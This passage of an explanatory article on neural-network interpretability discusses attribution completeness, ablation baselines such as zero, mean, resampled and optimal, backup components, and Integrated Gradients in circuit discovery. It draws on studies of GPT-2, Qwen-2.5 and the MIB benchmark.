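One commenter on Apollo Research's post rejected completeness. They saw no reason to care about the network's slope at the baseline, and thought no sensible method could achieve completeness, either for hidden units or for attribution in general. Someone replied that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised, and that numbers without such a constraint hardly count as attributions. Neither side claimed to be confident.

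The reply is weaker than it looks, because large positive and negative credits can cancel, as in the earlier example of x₁ − 3x₂. Apollo Research also gives up completeness when it combines results from many inputs, because it takes the root mean square of each unit's credits, and these averages don't add up to the change in the later layer. For example, a unit with a credit of 2 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half scores 2 instead of 0. Apollo Research reports that the averages work well enough in practice, which suggests that completeness isn't essential for finding strong connections.

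The post's defenders also argue that Integrated Gradients takes less computation when a researcher wants to know how much each connection between two layers matters to the final output. If each layer has d units, cutting the d² connections one at a time takes d² runs of the network. Integrated Gradients takes about d forward and backward runs for each step along the path. With 768 units per layer, as in GPT-2 small, and five steps, that is about 3,840 runs in each direction, compared with 589,824 runs for cutting. For a single connection, cutting takes less computation because it needs only one run.

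The reduction in computation is smaller when only the later units' responses are needed. A single run with one earlier unit switched off shows how all d later units respond, so d runs are enough.

### What should replace a missing activation?

Researchers call it ablation when they remove a unit, or a larger component of the network, by overwriting its activation. The replacement value is a baseline under another name, and there are several common choices. Suppose a unit returns 1 and 3 equally often, and the rest of the network squares it, so the output should be 1 or 9:

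| Replacement | Value used | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
| Resampled (the value from a random input) | 1 or 3 | 32 |
| Mean | 2 | 17 |
| Optimal (the constant with the smallest error) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 16 |

The unit seems more than twice as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains such gaps by two effects. Ablation deletes information about the input, but the replacement value can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. For instance, an activation taken from another sentence might make later layers behave as if the input had mentioned a different person.

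They want to measure deletion alone, so they look for the constant a that minimises the average loss:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the network's normal output, M(X, a) is its output with the activation set to a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's loss is an average of the losses for different constants.

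Li and Janson compared the replacements on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, which had to complete sentences like "When Ann and Tom got home, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. They attribute most of what the other methods measured to spoofing.

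An optimal constant isn't necessarily neutral, though. If the right answer were the same for most sentences, the best constant might push the network towards that answer. The best constant also depends on the task and on which other components are missing, so it has to be found again for every circuit (a small set of components and connections that might do the task alone).

The choice of replacement can change what researchers conclude about a circuit. Other researchers had worked out by hand which circuits in GPT-2 small complete these sentences, and which complete year ranges such as "from 1812 to 18". With optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit, the best circuits of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade circuit's on the first task and 42% lower on the second. With the other replacements, circuits with fewer connections had losses 84–85% and 70–84% lower,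 respectively. The handmade circuits therefore look much closer to the best possible under optimal ablation than under the other replacements. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because people chose those circuits through careful study, but this assumes that they chose the right circuits.

Similar differences appear in work on where a network stores facts. Researchers hide the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and test which layers can restore the right answer. When Li and Janson hid the subject with an optimal constant in the larger GPT-2-XL, one group of five attention layers, which move information between words, recovered 43% of the lost probability. With random noise, no group of five recovered more than about 20%, and many layers seemed to contribute a little.

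Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores for known circuits were highly sensitive to such details. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had used the same procedure. They also point out that replacing activations with mean or resampled values removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, if every sentence in the data ends just before a name, the ablation doesn't remove the information that a name comes next.

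Many researchers use this on purpose. In counterfactual ablation, the replacement comes from a matched sentence that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the name of the giver. The choice of sentence determines what the ablation measures, much as a contrastive baseline does for input features. If the matched sentence swaps a name for a random one, the circuit has to account for why the model prefers the right name to a random one, but not for why it produces a name at all.

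### Backup components

Some networks contain backup components, which take over when another component is removed. Suppose the main component contributes 1 to the output, and a backup adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 1. Normally the backup contributes 0, but if we remove the main component, the backup contributes 1 and the output stays the same.

This is saturation inside a network, with one difference from the running example. There, both features supplied evidence at once, whereas here the backup is inactive until the main component fails. If a and b, each between 0 and 1, state how far the two components are switched on, the output is a + b(1 − a). The credit now also depends on whether the backup may respond:

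| How credit is measured | Main component | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one component and let the other respond | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one component and hold the other at its normal output | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline Shapley, with a and b as features | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated Gradients, with a and b as features | ½ | ½ |

The two fairness rules agree because the interaction between a and b is a simple product. Their equal split reflects that either component could have produced the output, but it hides that only one of them did. Holding the backup fixed is the right choice for explaining how the network produced this particular output, while removing a component safely calls for letting the backup respond, and neither purpose needs a fair division. None of these credits shows by itself that disabling the behaviour requires removing both components together.

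### Integrated Gradients in circuit tracing

Searching for circuits by ablation is slow because even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that estimates the effect of each replacement by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. It is a form of gradient × input for connections, and it fails in the same way where the gradient is near zero.

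Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore replaced the single gradient with gradients averaged over five blends of the original and the counterfactual sentence. The need for this is especially clear when researchers measure the effect of a replacement, as they often do, by how far the network's predictions move from its normal predictions. Before any replacement this distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and the faster single-gradient method gives every connection zero credit.

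On six tasks with GPT-2 small, the circuits found with averaged gradients reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those found with a single gradient. Circuits based on actual ablations still did better in some cases.

Marks and colleagues (2024) used Integrated Gradients in their work on sparse feature circuits. Their units are features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. They blend activations instead of input sentences, so they must repeat the calculation for each layer.

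The two methods can give different credits. In the earlier example with h₁ = x, h₂ = x² and output h₁·h₂, blending activations gives (½, ½). Blending inputs and averaging the gradients gives (⅓, ½), which adds up to ⅚ of the output's change. Hanna and colleagues multiply the average gradient by the unit's total change, while conductance weights the gradient at each point by how much the unit changes there. Their method therefore doesn't satisfy completeness in hidden layers, although it uses the Integrated Gradients formula.

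Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on several small language models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Their main score measures how far circuits of many sizes are from reproducing the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit. For that model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so higher is better.

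| Method and replacement | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ablation, counterfactual | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| One gradient, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| One gradient, optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| One gradient, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Blended inputs, counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
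| Blended activations, counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Blending helped a lot on the name task with Qwen-2.5 but not with GPT-2 small, where changing the replacement from the mean to a counterfactual mattered far more. On the hardest set of science questions, which Mueller and colleagues ran only on Llama-3.1, a single gradient scored 0.18 (lower is better), compared with 0.22 for blended inputs and 0.37 for blended activations. Blended inputs did best on average across the tasks.

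Counterfactual replacements did better partly because Mueller and colleagues also used them to evaluate the circuits. The model with the known circuit gives a fairer comparison of baselines, because its evaluation doesn't depend on a replacement. There, the single-gradient method did slightly better with mean or optimal values than with counterfactual ones, but this is only one small model.

The poor results for actual ablation on Qwen-2.5 are surprising, since the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. They also note that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, as one would expect if the network had backups. But a method that evaluates many connections at once, learning which to keep, scored 0.03 on both name tasks and 0.20 on multiple choice,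 so it did not beat the blended methods either. Backups may explain part of the result, but the benchmark doesn't establish this.
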